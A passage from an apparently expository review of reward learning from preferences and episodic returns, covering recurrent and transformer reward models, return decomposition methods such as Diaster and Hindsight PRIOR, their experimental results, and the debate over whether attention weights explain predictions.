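| Charger | 7.783 / 0.025 | 0.689 / 0.037 | 0.628 / 0.005 | 0.125 / 0.001 |
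| Lunar Lander | 2.297 / 0.000075 | 0.416 / 0.001202 | 1.223 / 0.000093 | 0.501 / 0.000074 |

The skip-connection model had the lowest step error on all five tasks and the lowest score error on three. On Key, the embedding-space LSTM predicted scores best, with an error of 0.360 against 0.391 for the skip-connection model, but this difference is small relative to the standard errors of 0.055 and 0.083. Its step error was about ten times as high, at 0.010 against 0.001. The baseline, which has no memory and so cannot represent the key, had a step error of 0.011. The embedding-space LSTM had therefore learned to predict the score, but the step rewards extracted from it were hardly better than the baseline's.

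Timer is a more extreme example. The true step rewards are −1, 0 or 1, but the embedding-space LSTM had a squared error of 101.8, so its step rewards were typically off by about 10. It still predicted scores far better than the baseline did, so large positive and negative errors must have cancelled when the step rewards were added up. Early and colleagues think the likely cause is that training never computes these step rewards.

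Cancelling errors also occurred in Lunar Lander, including in models that learn step rewards directly. All true rewards in that task are positive or zero, but many models predicted negative rewards for some steps and compensated with excessive rewards for others. Changing the output layer to discourage negative values helped, but some training runs still got stuck.

The table therefore shows only the five of ten Lunar Lander models with the lowest step-reward error. This selection would not be possible with human scores, because the true step rewards would be unknown. However, most of the rejected models also predicted trajectory scores poorly. The change to the output layer also relied on knowing the sign of the true rewards.

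### From learned rewards to policies

The team then trained agents on the rewards from the three LSTM designs. Each agent received its position and the reward model's hidden state, because position alone doesn't show whether the agent has the key. For comparison, the team trained other agents on the true reward, with or without the true hidden information. Those without the hidden information did very badly.

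The skip-connection model produced the best policies of the three designs. On Timer and Lunar Lander, these policies collected more true reward than agents trained on the true reward with full information. The largest difference between the designs in Lunar Lander was in hovering, which agents reliably learned with the skip-connection model but almost never with the other two LSTMs.

One would not have predicted this from the average step errors on Lunar Lander, which were 0.000093 for the instance-space LSTM and 0.000074 for the skip-connection model. The difference is smaller than the standard error of the first figure.

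Some of the learned reward's errors probably helped. The true reward is the same throughout the hover zone, but the best skip-connection model gave a higher reward in the upper half, where a craft is less likely to drop out of the zone by accident. It also gave some reward on the way up from the pad and small penalties near the edges of the screen, where the craft could end the episode by leaving.

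The researchers tested the effect of bad labels on the four simpler tasks by swapping scores between trajectories. In general, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped before the skip-connection model did as badly as the baseline did with correct scores. The exception was step error on Timer, which varied unpredictably.

Random swaps only partly imitate human mistakes. People are more likely to make consistent mistakes, such as overlooking the same kind of error every time, and a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were part of the reward. People also struggle to give a trajectory an exact score, and they would label far fewer than 5,000. Early and colleagues leave the form and scarcity of human labels to later work. Their results do not show whether real evaluators' judgements depend on history in the way the equation assumes. Kim, Park and colleagues later included an LSTM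 reward model in their tests on human comparisons.

### Reading the hidden state

Early and colleagues plotted each two-number hidden state as a point, coloured by the true situation at that step. For the skip-connection model on Timer, the points lay along a curve in order of time, with a sparse stretch around step 50, when the treasure changes from a penalty to a reward. On Key, states with and without the key formed separate groups.

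The Key groups also split by which side of the square the agent had started from, which does not affect the reward. A plot can show that the hidden state contains some information, but not that the head network uses it.

The team also wrote probe trajectories by hand to test particular behaviours, and examined the model's hidden state at each step. In Charger, the agent has to divide its time between charging and treasure. The best probe had a true return of 44.2, while one that left the charging zone too early had 33.6 and one that stayed too long had 30.0. The hidden state tracked the charge level in these probes and in a harder one that moved in and out of the charging zone.

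In one probe of the Key task, the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there until the end. The model's hidden state started in the region for an agent in the treasure zone without a key, but gradually drifted into the region for an agent that had one. An agent that found this error could earn predicted reward without collecting the key. This model had the lowest step error of the ten skip-connection models trained on Key, so the problem could not be detected from the average error.

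The researchers suspect that the training data caused the error. They had made sure that many trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but not that many stayed in the treasure zone for long without it. Time spent in the zone was therefore correlated with having the key, and the model could use one as a sign of the other. The researchers suggest that including more long stays without the key might have reduced the error.

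Probes test the model more directly than plots, because they change the input and check what happens. But the researchers knew that the key mattered, so they could write a trajectory without it. With a human evaluator, nobody would have the true hidden state to colour the plot, and the person writing the probes would have to guess what the evaluator remembers.

### Cutting an episode in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, trained a recurrent network on pieces of an episode as well as the whole. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode $\tau$ at a step $c$ and requires the predicted rewards of the two pieces to add up to the episode's return:

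$$\hat R(\tau_{0:c}) + \hat R(\tau_{c:T}) \approx R_{\text{ep}}(\tau)$$

During training, Diaster cuts the episode at a random point, so over time it applies the equation at every point. The reward for a step is then the predicted reward for the episode up to and including that step, minus the predicted reward up to the step before. Unlike the embedding-space LSTM, Diaster's network is trained on initial segments of every length, so training constrains its predictions for partial episodes.

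One return from a 1,000-step episode can yield nearly a thousand of these equations. They add no information from the environment, because they all follow from the assumption that an episode's value is the sum of its pieces' values. That assumption fails in the Key task. If the cut falls between the key and the treasure, the second piece looks the same whether or not the agent collected the key, but its true rewards differ.

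Lin and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the current state and action. They train a second network on the step differences, with only the current state and action as input, which averages out the effect of different histories. When they omitted this network and gave the agent the history-dependent differences, performance fell on all four tasks they tried. Early and colleagues handled the dependence on history by giving the agent the hidden state.

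The experiments used simulated robots that received their total reward only at the end of an episode, with no human judges. The learned step rewards mostly rose with the robot's forward movement, which earns most of the true reward. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the pieces add up as required, the step rewards lead to nearly optimal policies, but the step rewards need not equal the true ones. As with shaping, rewards can differ by an amount that depends on the state and still favour the same actions.

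One or five cuts worked best on the four tasks tested. The method did poorly with no cuts, where it only learns to predict the return, and with a cut after every step, where it adds up independent step rewards like the standard model.

Diaster learned better policies than RUDDER on all seven tasks. It also learned faster than two other methods on most tasks, but fell slightly behind both on one. One of those two methods gives every step in an episode the same reward, based on the episode's return, and learns no attribution. This can work because good actions occur more often in good episodes, so their average reward rises over time. Because these uniform rewards perform competitively, a good policy is weak evidence that a method has found the steps responsible for the return.

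The other competitor comes from *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021), which estimates each episode's return from a random subset of its steps. If the subset contains only one step, the method reduces to the equal division, but larger subsets allow the model to distinguish between steps.

### Later work on histories and bags

Models that depend on history can have trouble with trajectories longer than those they were trained on. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a reward network that takes in one step at a time with a transformer, which can take in all the preceding steps. The experiments confirmed that the transformer had limitations on episodes longer than its training segments. The paper did not test an LSTM, but the drift in the Key probe suggests that a recurrent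 model could have similar trouble when it must keep track of something for longer than usual.

*Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* applies the idea of bags to rewards for shorter sequences of actions within an episode, such as completing one manoeuvre while driving. *EBaReT* (2025) does the same for automated bidding on advertisements, where sales are sporadic. It scores each step with a separately trained network and divides the bag's total reward among the steps in proportion to the exponential of their scores, so the shares always add up to the correct total, even if the scores are wrong.

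*RREDCoT* (2026) applies return redistribution to language models that reason step by step. It gives segments of the reasoning different amounts of credit while preserving the original return, and reports a greater improvement than GRPO, a common training algorithm that gives every token in an answer the same credit. Several GRPO variants also adjust the credit for individual tokens but do not preserve the return, so they can change which policy is optimal.

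## Preference Transformer: learned weights for the moments that matter

The recurrent networks that Early and colleagues tested let earlier events change the value of a later step, but they still added up the step rewards with equal weight. In 2023, Kim and colleagues introduced Preference Transformer, a reward model that learns how much weight to give each step. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Transformers use an operation called attention, which takes a weighted average of information from different positions in a sequence and learns from data how to set the weights. Preference Transformer uses attention first to give each step a reward, and then again to give it an importance weight.

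### Rewards from the past, weights from the whole segment

For a segment $A$ with $H$ steps, let $\hat r_t$ be the reward for step $t$ and $w_t$ its importance weight. The model's score for the segment is

$$S(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of a preference, with these scores in place of the plain sums.

For each step, a causal transformer produces a vector that summarises the segment using only that step and the ones before it. A further layer turns this vector into the reward $\hat r_t$ and two more vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$, which determine the weights.

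The weights come from a second attention layer that works in both directions. It compares the query of each step $i$ with the key of every step $t$, and converts the results into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{it} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_{t'}}}$$

The output for step $i$ is the average of all the rewards, weighted by these shares. The model then averages the $H$ outputs, and changing the order of the sums gives the importance weights:

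$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it}\,\hat r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}$$

The weight of a step is therefore the average share of attention it receives from all the steps in the segment. This average includes attention from later steps, so the weight on a turn in a maze can depend on whether the robot went on to reach the goal, although the reward for the turn cannot.

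The weights always add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards instead of a total. If the weights are equal, each is $1/H$, and the rewards can be $H$ times as large to offset the smaller weights.

### Different rewards behind the same prediction

Suppose a three-step segment has weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 2 and 1. The steps contribute 0.1, 1.6 and 0.1 to the score, which is 1.8. Equal weights of one third with rewards of 0.3, 4.8 and 0.3 give the same contributions. The middle step could therefore have twice the reward of its neighbours and eight times the weight, or 16 times the reward and be no more important than they are. A preference label for this segment can't be used to decide between these explanations, because both produce the same score.

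Other segments narrow the choice, because the same network has to produce rewards and weights for all of them. But the reward at the last step can depend on everything in the segment, so a network with equal weights could give the three steps rewards of 0, 0 and 5.4 and still get 1.8. The recurrent networks had the same running-total problem. In principle the model never needs unequal weights to fit the preferences, so whether it learns sensible ones depends on its design and training.

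Ignoring the split and reporting only each step's contribution, $w_t \hat r_t$, doesn't solve the problem, because the contributions depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, and the labels don't determine that either. If we subtract 2 from every reward in every segment, every score falls by 2 and no prediction changes. With the unequal weights, the contributions become −0.1, 0 and −0.1, so the step that accounted for most of the score now contributes nothing.

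Measuring rewards from the segment's own average solves this problem. If $\bar r$ is the plain average of the rewards, the score equals

$$S(A) = \bar r + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(w_t - \tfrac{1}{H}\right)(\hat r_t - \bar r)$$

In the example with unequal weights, the plain average is about 1.33 and the weights add about 0.47 to it. A weight affects the prediction only where the reward differs from the average, so if the rewards in a segment are nearly equal, even a large spike in the weights barely changes the prediction.

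### What the agent optimises

Kim and colleagues train the policy on the rewards alone, without the weights. In the example, the agent would receive rewards of 1, 2 and 1 from the version of the model with unequal weights, and 0.3, 4.8 and 0.3 from the version with equal weights. Three ordinary steps are worth more than one middle step in the first version and much less in the second. The two versions fit the human choice equally well but could train very different policies. The weights may therefore describe accurately why the model predicted a preference and still be a poor guide to what the agent is trying to achieve.

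Whether dropping the weights is a mistake depends on what they represent. If a stumble got extra weight only because it caught the evaluator's attention, policy training should probably ignore that weight. But if the evaluator gave extra weight to reaching the goal because the goal matters more, dropping the weights loses that information. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work.

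Preference Transformer also shifts and rescales the learned rewards before training, using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset. The shift sets the constant that the preferences leave undetermined.

The policy's input is only the current state, even though its reward depends on the past. Early and colleagues avoided this mismatch by giving their agents the reward model's memory. Kim and colleagues tried something similar, adding the previous step's predicted reward to the agent's input, but average scores fell from 49.35 to 37.79 on maze tasks and from 83.72 to 76.91 on locomotion. They suspect that the training algorithm's settings suited the ordinary input better.

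### Results with expert labels

The experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't gather new experience. The researchers provided the labels themselves by comparing pairs of three-second clips. They made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset, which took ten minutes or less for most datasets.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. In the locomotion tasks, robots hop or walk, and in the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. For each kind of task, the table shows averages over four datasets and eight runs. For AntMaze and locomotion, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert, while the manipulation scores are success rates. The scripted labels come from a program that compares total task rewards.

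| Task | Labels | Independent steps | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Manipulation | Human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
| Manipulation | Scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

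Among the rewards learned from human labels, Preference Transformer had the highest average on all three kinds of task. Its lead on AntMaze is large. On locomotion, most of its lead over the independent-step model comes from one hopper dataset, where Preference Transformer averaged 84.54 and the independent-step model averaged 11.56 with a standard deviation of 30.27. On manipulation, its lead of about two points is smaller than the variation between runs.

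The researchers again acted as judges, this time comparing videos of the trained AntMaze agents without knowing which reward model had trained each one. Across 40 trials, they preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer to those trained with either alternative. They skipped pairs in which both agents had failed equally.

In a separate experiment, a simulated hopper learned to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons, while an agent whose reward scored each step independently did not. A reward for double backflips has to depend on how many times the robot has already rotated, so this result shows that including history in the reward helps, but it provides little evidence about the importance weights.

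The same uncertainty affects the main results. The LSTM model also uses history, but it weights every step equally and processes history with a different kind of network. The 25-point difference on AntMaze between it and Preference Transformer could therefore come from the weights, the network, or both. Kim and colleagues did not test the intermediate case, their own causal transformer with every weight fixed at $1/H$.

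The program that produces the scripted labels adds up rewards with equal weight, so there are no special moments for the learned weights to find. Preference Transformer still scored 50.00 on AntMaze with these labels, against 26.31 for a model that scored each step independently. The team suggests that access to history helped it learn a reward that is easier for the agent to learn from. Much of the improvement on AntMaze can therefore be explained without human sensitivity to striking moments.

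### Human and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues found that their own labels often differed from the script's, on every kind of task. In one AntMaze pair, the script chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped over. The human labeller chose the other clip. In a pair from the walking task, the script's label didn't account for a fall.

Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, which told labellers to mark down a robot that was falling or heading the wrong way, even if it was nearer the goal or had travelled further. The task reward has no such rule, so a person who follows the instructions will disagree with the script in those cases. The disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on scripted labels alone. With scripted labels, a reward model that judged each step independently scored almost the same as Preference Transformer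 on locomotion, and a gap appeared only with human labels.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected labels on a larger scale from about 100 paid crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. They gave the workers instructions and five worked examples for each task, and discarded labels from workers who did too poorly on a set that experts had also labelled. This process brought agreement with the experts to 98% on one simulated driving task.

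In three driving scenarios, policies trained on the crowd's preferences succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for a hand-written reward with eight components. In one left turn, the policy trained on crowd labels waited behind a stopped car, while the one trained on the hand-written reward hit it. Crowd labels also gave higher average scores than scripted ones on all five Atari games tested, though the difference was tiny on three.

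### Tests by other teams

Preference Transformer's advantage over independent steps depends heavily on how carefully researchers train the simpler model. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) reports results for a new version of the independent-step model, using the same human labels for locomotion and manipulation. The researchers tuned its training and cut random shorter pieces from the labelled clips to make the examples more varied. Averaging the scores over the eight datasets in the paper's table gives 67.6 for the original independent-step model, 79.2 for Preference Transformer and 83.7 for the new version. The new version beat Preference Transformer on five of the eight.

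This comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers copied the Preference Transformer scores from the original paper and gave that larger model no similar tuning. They also left out AntMaze, where Preference Transformer had done best. But the result still shows that a reward with no history or importance weights can be enough for these locomotion and manipulation tasks.

Yuan and colleagues did include AntMaze, and trained both kinds of reward model themselves on the crowd labels. They used three offline training algorithms: conservative Q-learning (CQL), TD3BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kim and colleagues had also used. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated hand, such as hammering a nail or opening a door. Each table cell gives the average score with the reward model that scores each step independently, then the average score with their version of Preference Transformer.

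| Task | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 55.94 / 56.12 | 37.06 / 50.14 | 23.75 / 25.43 |
| Locomotion | 73.29 / 69.09 | 50.14 / 55.65 | 51.86 / 71.76 |
| Adroit | 49.33 / 54.08 | 40.2 / 42.22 | 1.83 / 5.62 |

The transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine cells, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that it captures key events in a way that fits human judgement. The size of its advantage depends on the training algorithm. With IQL, the AntMaze averages are almost identical. On the four AntMaze datasets from the original study, the transformer averages 51.1 and the simpler model, which scores each step independently, averages 51.7. Kim and colleagues had found 49.35 and 20.16, so the gap closed mainly because the simpler model's score more than doubled.

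The result reversed on the hopper dataset that accounted for most of the transformer's original locomotion lead. With crowd labels and IQL, the independent-step model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.65. Different labels may explain part of the reversal, and so may the implementation, since Yuan and colleagues used three networks together for the independent-step model and only one for the transformer. They also ran each experiment only three times, and some averages depend on a single unstable dataset. For example, most of the transformer's lead on Adroit with IQL comes from one hammering dataset, where the independent-step score had a standard deviation of 62.

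Neither team tested the importance weights separately from the use of history. With some training algorithms, the crowd results favor the full model over one that treats steps independently, but they don't show that the weights cause the improvement.

### Whether the weights explain the prediction

The direct evidence for treating the weights as an attribution consists of illustrated examples. Kim and colleagues plotted rewards and weights for two AntMaze segments, one successful and one failed. The rewards rose as the robot approached the goal and stayed low when it struggled in a corner and flipped. The weights instead spiked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. Videos of further examples show similar patterns.

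These spikes occur at moments a person would plausibly notice. But the team chose the examples and did not measure how often spikes coincide with important events across the dataset. It also didn't alter the turn or the flip to see whether the predicted preference changed. By the formula above, a spike at a step with an average reward would have little effect.

Deleting a step can also change the score by a different amount than its weight suggests. In the three-step example, the middle step contributes 1.6 of the 1.8. If we remove it, the other two steps share all the weight. If each gets half and keeps its reward of 1, the score falls by only 0.8, to 1.0.

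Researchers in language processing had already argued about whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested text models that combined a recurrent network with attention. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

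They compared attention weights with the effect of deleting each word and with gradients, which gradient saliency maps use. For movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging. They also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was".

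In a recurrent network, the numbers at the position of "waste" also carry information about the surrounding words, so a high weight there need not mean that the word itself is important. The causal transformer in Preference Transformer also mixes information across positions, but only from earlier steps. A spike in weight when a robot flips could therefore reflect the flip or the stumble that led to it.

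Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the test with alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with the same network that produces the prediction, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights separately for each example. Their test therefore didn't show that one trained model could produce the alternative weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation even if others are possible.

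"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed checks that would suit Preference Transformer well. One is to retrain the model with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets this hardly affected accuracy, and the paper concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did contribute. The same check on Preference Transformer would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the history, but that experiment is missing.

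Another check is to train the model from different random starting points and see whether the weights stay similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter found them fairly stable for short movie-review sentences but much less stable for text about patients without diabetes. Kim and colleagues could have compared the weights across the eight reward models they trained for each task, but they reported only how well the resulting policies performed.

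Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word on its own. On the diabetes task, the simpler model's F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. The transferred weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. The team then trained a model to make similar predictions with different attention weights. In the simpler model, those weights did much worse than the original ones on three of four datasets and equally well on the fourth. The same test could be tried with robots by giving Preference Transformer's weights to a reward model that scores each step on its own and measuring whether it predicts preferences better.

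*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs a prediction depends on, when saliency methods already exist to measure that. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the dispute unlikely to end soon.

Saliency methods would test whether the weights describe the model, but not whether they match what mattered to the person. To test that, researchers would need evaluators to mark the decisive moments. Yuan and colleagues had annotators mark key steps in a different maze task, but used the marks to set subgoals for the agent.

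## Importance weights taken from a prediction model or from demonstrations

Preference Transformer has to learn both a reward and a weight for every step from the same preference labels, and the labels can't separate the two. Other methods take the weights from a model that predicts how the environment will behave, or from a recording of an expert doing the task, and learn only the rewards from the labels. Either source adds information that the labels lack, but that information describes the environment or the expert and may not match what the evaluator cared about.

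### Steps that help predict what happens next

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, assume that people judging a segment attend only to the few moments that sum it up, and that these moments also best predict what comes later. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. It then runs each labelled segment through the transformer and records how much attention each step receives when the model predicts the final state. The average of this attention over the model's layers is the step's importance weight, $\alpha_t$. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

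The reward model is a separate network that scores each step from its state and action. Hindsight PRIOR takes the reward model's own predicted return for the segment, $\hat R(A)$, and divides it among the $T$ steps in proportion to the weights:

$$r^{\text{target}}_t = \alpha_t\,\hat R(A)$$

This is return redistribution, as in RUDDER, but with a predicted return instead of a known one. An added loss pulls the step rewards towards these targets:

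$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\,\hat R(A)\right)^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the preference labels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull.

Suppose a three-step segment has attention weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and a predicted return of 5. The targets are 0.5, 3 and 1.5. If the reward model currently gives the steps rewards of 2, 1 and 2, the added loss lowers the first and last rewards and raises the middle one. Training on the preference labels alone would not favor this change, since both sets of rewards add up to 5.

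In Hindsight PRIOR, the policy trains on rewards set using the importance weights, so the weights affect what the agent learns to do. In Preference Transformer, they affect only the predicted preference. However, Hindsight PRIOR also gives more reward to more important steps, so a step that is very informative about the future gets a large reward in a good segment, even if nothing good happened at that step.

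### What the targets cannot represent

Every target is either zero or has the same sign as the segment's return. If the true rewards are −1, 5 and 1, the return is again 5, but no set of attention weights can produce a target of −1 for the first step. In a segment with a negative return, the step with the most attention gets the lowest target, so a robot that stumbles repeatedly and then recovers impressively could be penalised most for the recovery.

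The reward model can partly avoid this restriction by adding a constant to every reward. Adding 2 to each true reward gives 1, 7 and 3, with a return of 11 and targets of 1.1, 6.6 and 3.3. The added loss falls from about 2.17 to 0.09, and comparisons between segments of equal length don't change. But the constant can still mislead the agent in a task that can end early.

The targets also depend on the reward model's own predictions. Rewards of 0.5, 3 and 1.5 match their targets exactly, as do −0.5, −3 and −1.5, or three zeros. The added loss therefore can't distinguish a good segment from a bad one. When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the preference labels barely affected training, the agent learned nothing. They conclude, as the formula also implies, that concentrating reward on important states isn't enough without preferences.

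### The earlier version with symbols

An earlier version of the method, in Verma and Metcalf's *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), does not have the sign restriction. It also uses attention from a model that predicts the next state, but compares it with the softmax of the step rewards. The softmax exponentiates the rewards and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Rewards of −1, 0.79 and 0.10 give shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which match the attention weights in the example exactly, even though one reward is negative. However, this loss fixes the gaps between the rewards regardless of how good the segment was.

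The 2022 version included another source of weights. A segment sometimes wins a comparison only because the other one was terrible, so its own steps deserve little credit. Verma and Metcalf therefore trained a classifier to predict the label from both segments, and used gradients to measure how much each step affected the prediction. They computed both kinds of weight from symbols, which are true-or-false facts about the agent's position, such as whether it is at the top edge.

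They tested this version on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent starts in the upper left corner and the goal is in the lower right. A program chose whichever trajectory stayed closer to the goal on average. The target reward was negative everywhere and decreased with distance from the goal. With 40 comparisons of eight-step segments, the method learned a reward with this structure and a policy that reached the goal. PEBBLE, the algorithm they built on, needed 96 comparisons. Both methods failed with segments of three or five steps.

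In another test, Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative. Both methods then led to the best policy, but the new method's reward was closer to the true one, with a distance of 0.54 against PEBBLE's 0.82 on a measure based on episode returns. A version that used the raw observations instead of symbols reached the goal but recovered the reward less well. The symbols had an advantage here because one of the eight was true only at the goal, in the lower right corner. Choosing the symbols would be harder in a task where nobody knows in advance which places matter.

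### Results in simulated robotics

The 2024 experiments used six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a window or a drawer, and three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. A program labelled pairs of 50-step segments by comparing their true returns. The labelling budget ranged from 400 to 10,000 comparisons on MetaWorld and was either 100 or 1,000 on the Control Suite. Verma and Metcalf added their loss to PEBBLE, which learns the reward and policy together as the agent gathers experience. They compared this version with three other extensions of PEBBLE: SURF, which generates extra labels automatically; RUNE, which explores where the reward is uncertain; and MRN, which uses the policy's performance to improve the reward.

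The paper's main result is that policies trained with Hindsight PRIOR recover 20% more reward on MetaWorld and 15% more on the Control Suite. The reward recovered is a policy's success rate or true return divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training. A method can therefore score higher by learning faster, and the measure doesn't show whether the individual step rewards are right.

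On MetaWorld, Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 and the four competing methods scored 0.53 to 0.56. On the Control Suite, it scored 0.59 and the others scored 0.48 to 0.55. The 20% and 15% match its lead over the average of the four competitors. Its lead over the best of them was about 18% on MetaWorld and 7% on the Control Suite. It scored highest on all six MetaWorld tasks, but on the Control Suite, SURF did better on the walker (0.66 against 0.60) and PEBBLE did slightly better on the four-legged robot.

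Hindsight PRIOR did substantially better than the other methods on some tasks. It reached 100% success at opening a window, while the others reached about 80%. It reached 100% at opening a door after about 350,000 steps of experience instead of 550,000. Labels arrived at regular intervals during training, so learning faster also meant using fewer labels.

Verma and Metcalf tested the effect of labeling mistakes by reversing 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels on the window task. Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% of its labels wrong it outperformed PEBBLE with perfect labels. This may be because the added loss limits how far a wrong label can distort the step rewards. But the errors were random and the test covered only one task. Errors from a person who consistently overlooks the same thing would be harder to correct for.

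### Correct credit or regularisation

An extra loss can help even if its targets are wrong. When there are few labels, a large network can fit them with erratic step rewards, and almost any regularisation towards simpler rewards may reduce this problem. To test whether Hindsight PRIOR credits the right steps, we need to compare it with a loss of the same form whose weights contain no information.

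Verma and Metcalf tried uniform weights, based on *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. Setting every $\alpha_t$ to $1/T$ makes every target the segment's average reward, so the added loss becomes the variance of the step rewards within the segment and only regularises them towards being equal. Uniform weights performed about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better in some cases, but Hindsight PRIOR learned faster and from fewer labels, so simple smoothing doesn't explain its gains.

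The ablations don't include random weights. Attention targets encourage differences between steps, which uniform targets discourage, and encouraging them might help even if the attention picks the wrong steps. Shuffling the attention weights within each segment would test this, but if the shuffle changed at every update, the targets would average out to uniform ones. A stricter test would use attention from an untrained prediction model, which would treat similar steps similarly without having learned anything about the environment.

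*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows why a random control matters. Its method groups a language model's correct solutions to a problem by procedural cues that recur in the text, then changes how much credit different solutions get. On a score based on success rates over many attempts, the method reached 36.19, compared with 32.64 for ordinary training and 34.09 for randomly assigned groups. About two-fifths of the gain therefore didn't depend on the groups being meaningful. The method divides credit among whole solutions instead of steps, so this proportion doesn't carry over to Hindsight PRIOR, but a similar effect there would have gone unnoticed without a random control.

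In another test, Verma and Metcalf tried to move the weights further from uniform by rescaling the attention weights to run from 0 to 1 and then applying a softmax. Performance stayed about the same. This operation can move the weights closer to uniform, although they describe it as amplifying the attention. For example, it turns weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 into about 0.19, 0.52 and 0.29. The largest weight always ends up about 2.7 times the smallest, however far apart they were before. The result suggests that the exact sizes of the weights matter little, but it doesn't show whether stronger contrasts would help or hurt.

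The prediction model might also improve results by helping the reward model capture how the environment works, even if it doesn't assign credit correctly. To check this, Verma and Metcalf dropped the attention targets and trained the reward network with a bisimulation loss, which places states close together in the network's internal representation if they have similar rewards and lead to similar states. This did slightly better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) supplies the same knowledge in another way, by training layers of the reward network to predict a representation of the next state as well as the reward. Comparing Hindsight PRIOR with that approach would show more clearly how much the attention targets add.

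The most direct test of whether the credit is correct would be to compare the step rewards with the true rewards. Verma and Metcalf had the true rewards, because they used them to produce the labels, but they reported how well the policies performed instead. The uniform control makes it likely that the location of the credit matters, but it doesn't establish that the credit is correct, since a reward in the wrong place can also make a task easier to learn.

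### Predictive steps and steps that matter to people

Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that a state can be important for prediction without being important to a person, and that people differ in what they consider important. They leave a comparison with human attention to future work. In one example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the model attended to the point where the character jumped from a platform towards a rope. Someone judging the jump might well attend to the same moment, but concerns such as a smooth landing, or not frightening a child nearby, may involve details that are of little use in predicting the next state.

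The robotics results can't show that the method captures human attention, because the labels came from a program that weighted every step equally, like the scripted labels for Preference Transformer. Any benefit must have another explanation. Steps with high attention may also have tended to have high rewards, or rewards at those steps may have been easier to learn from.

It is also unclear what the attention means in these tasks. The prediction model received the simulator's internal state, and for a simulated robot the current state and action should nearly determine the next state, so a good predictor would hardly need earlier steps. Verma and Metcalf found that their model did attend to earlier steps, but this may partly reflect how the transformer happened to solve the problem. The dispute over attention as explanation applies here too, because a high weight doesn't prove that changing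 the step would change the prediction.

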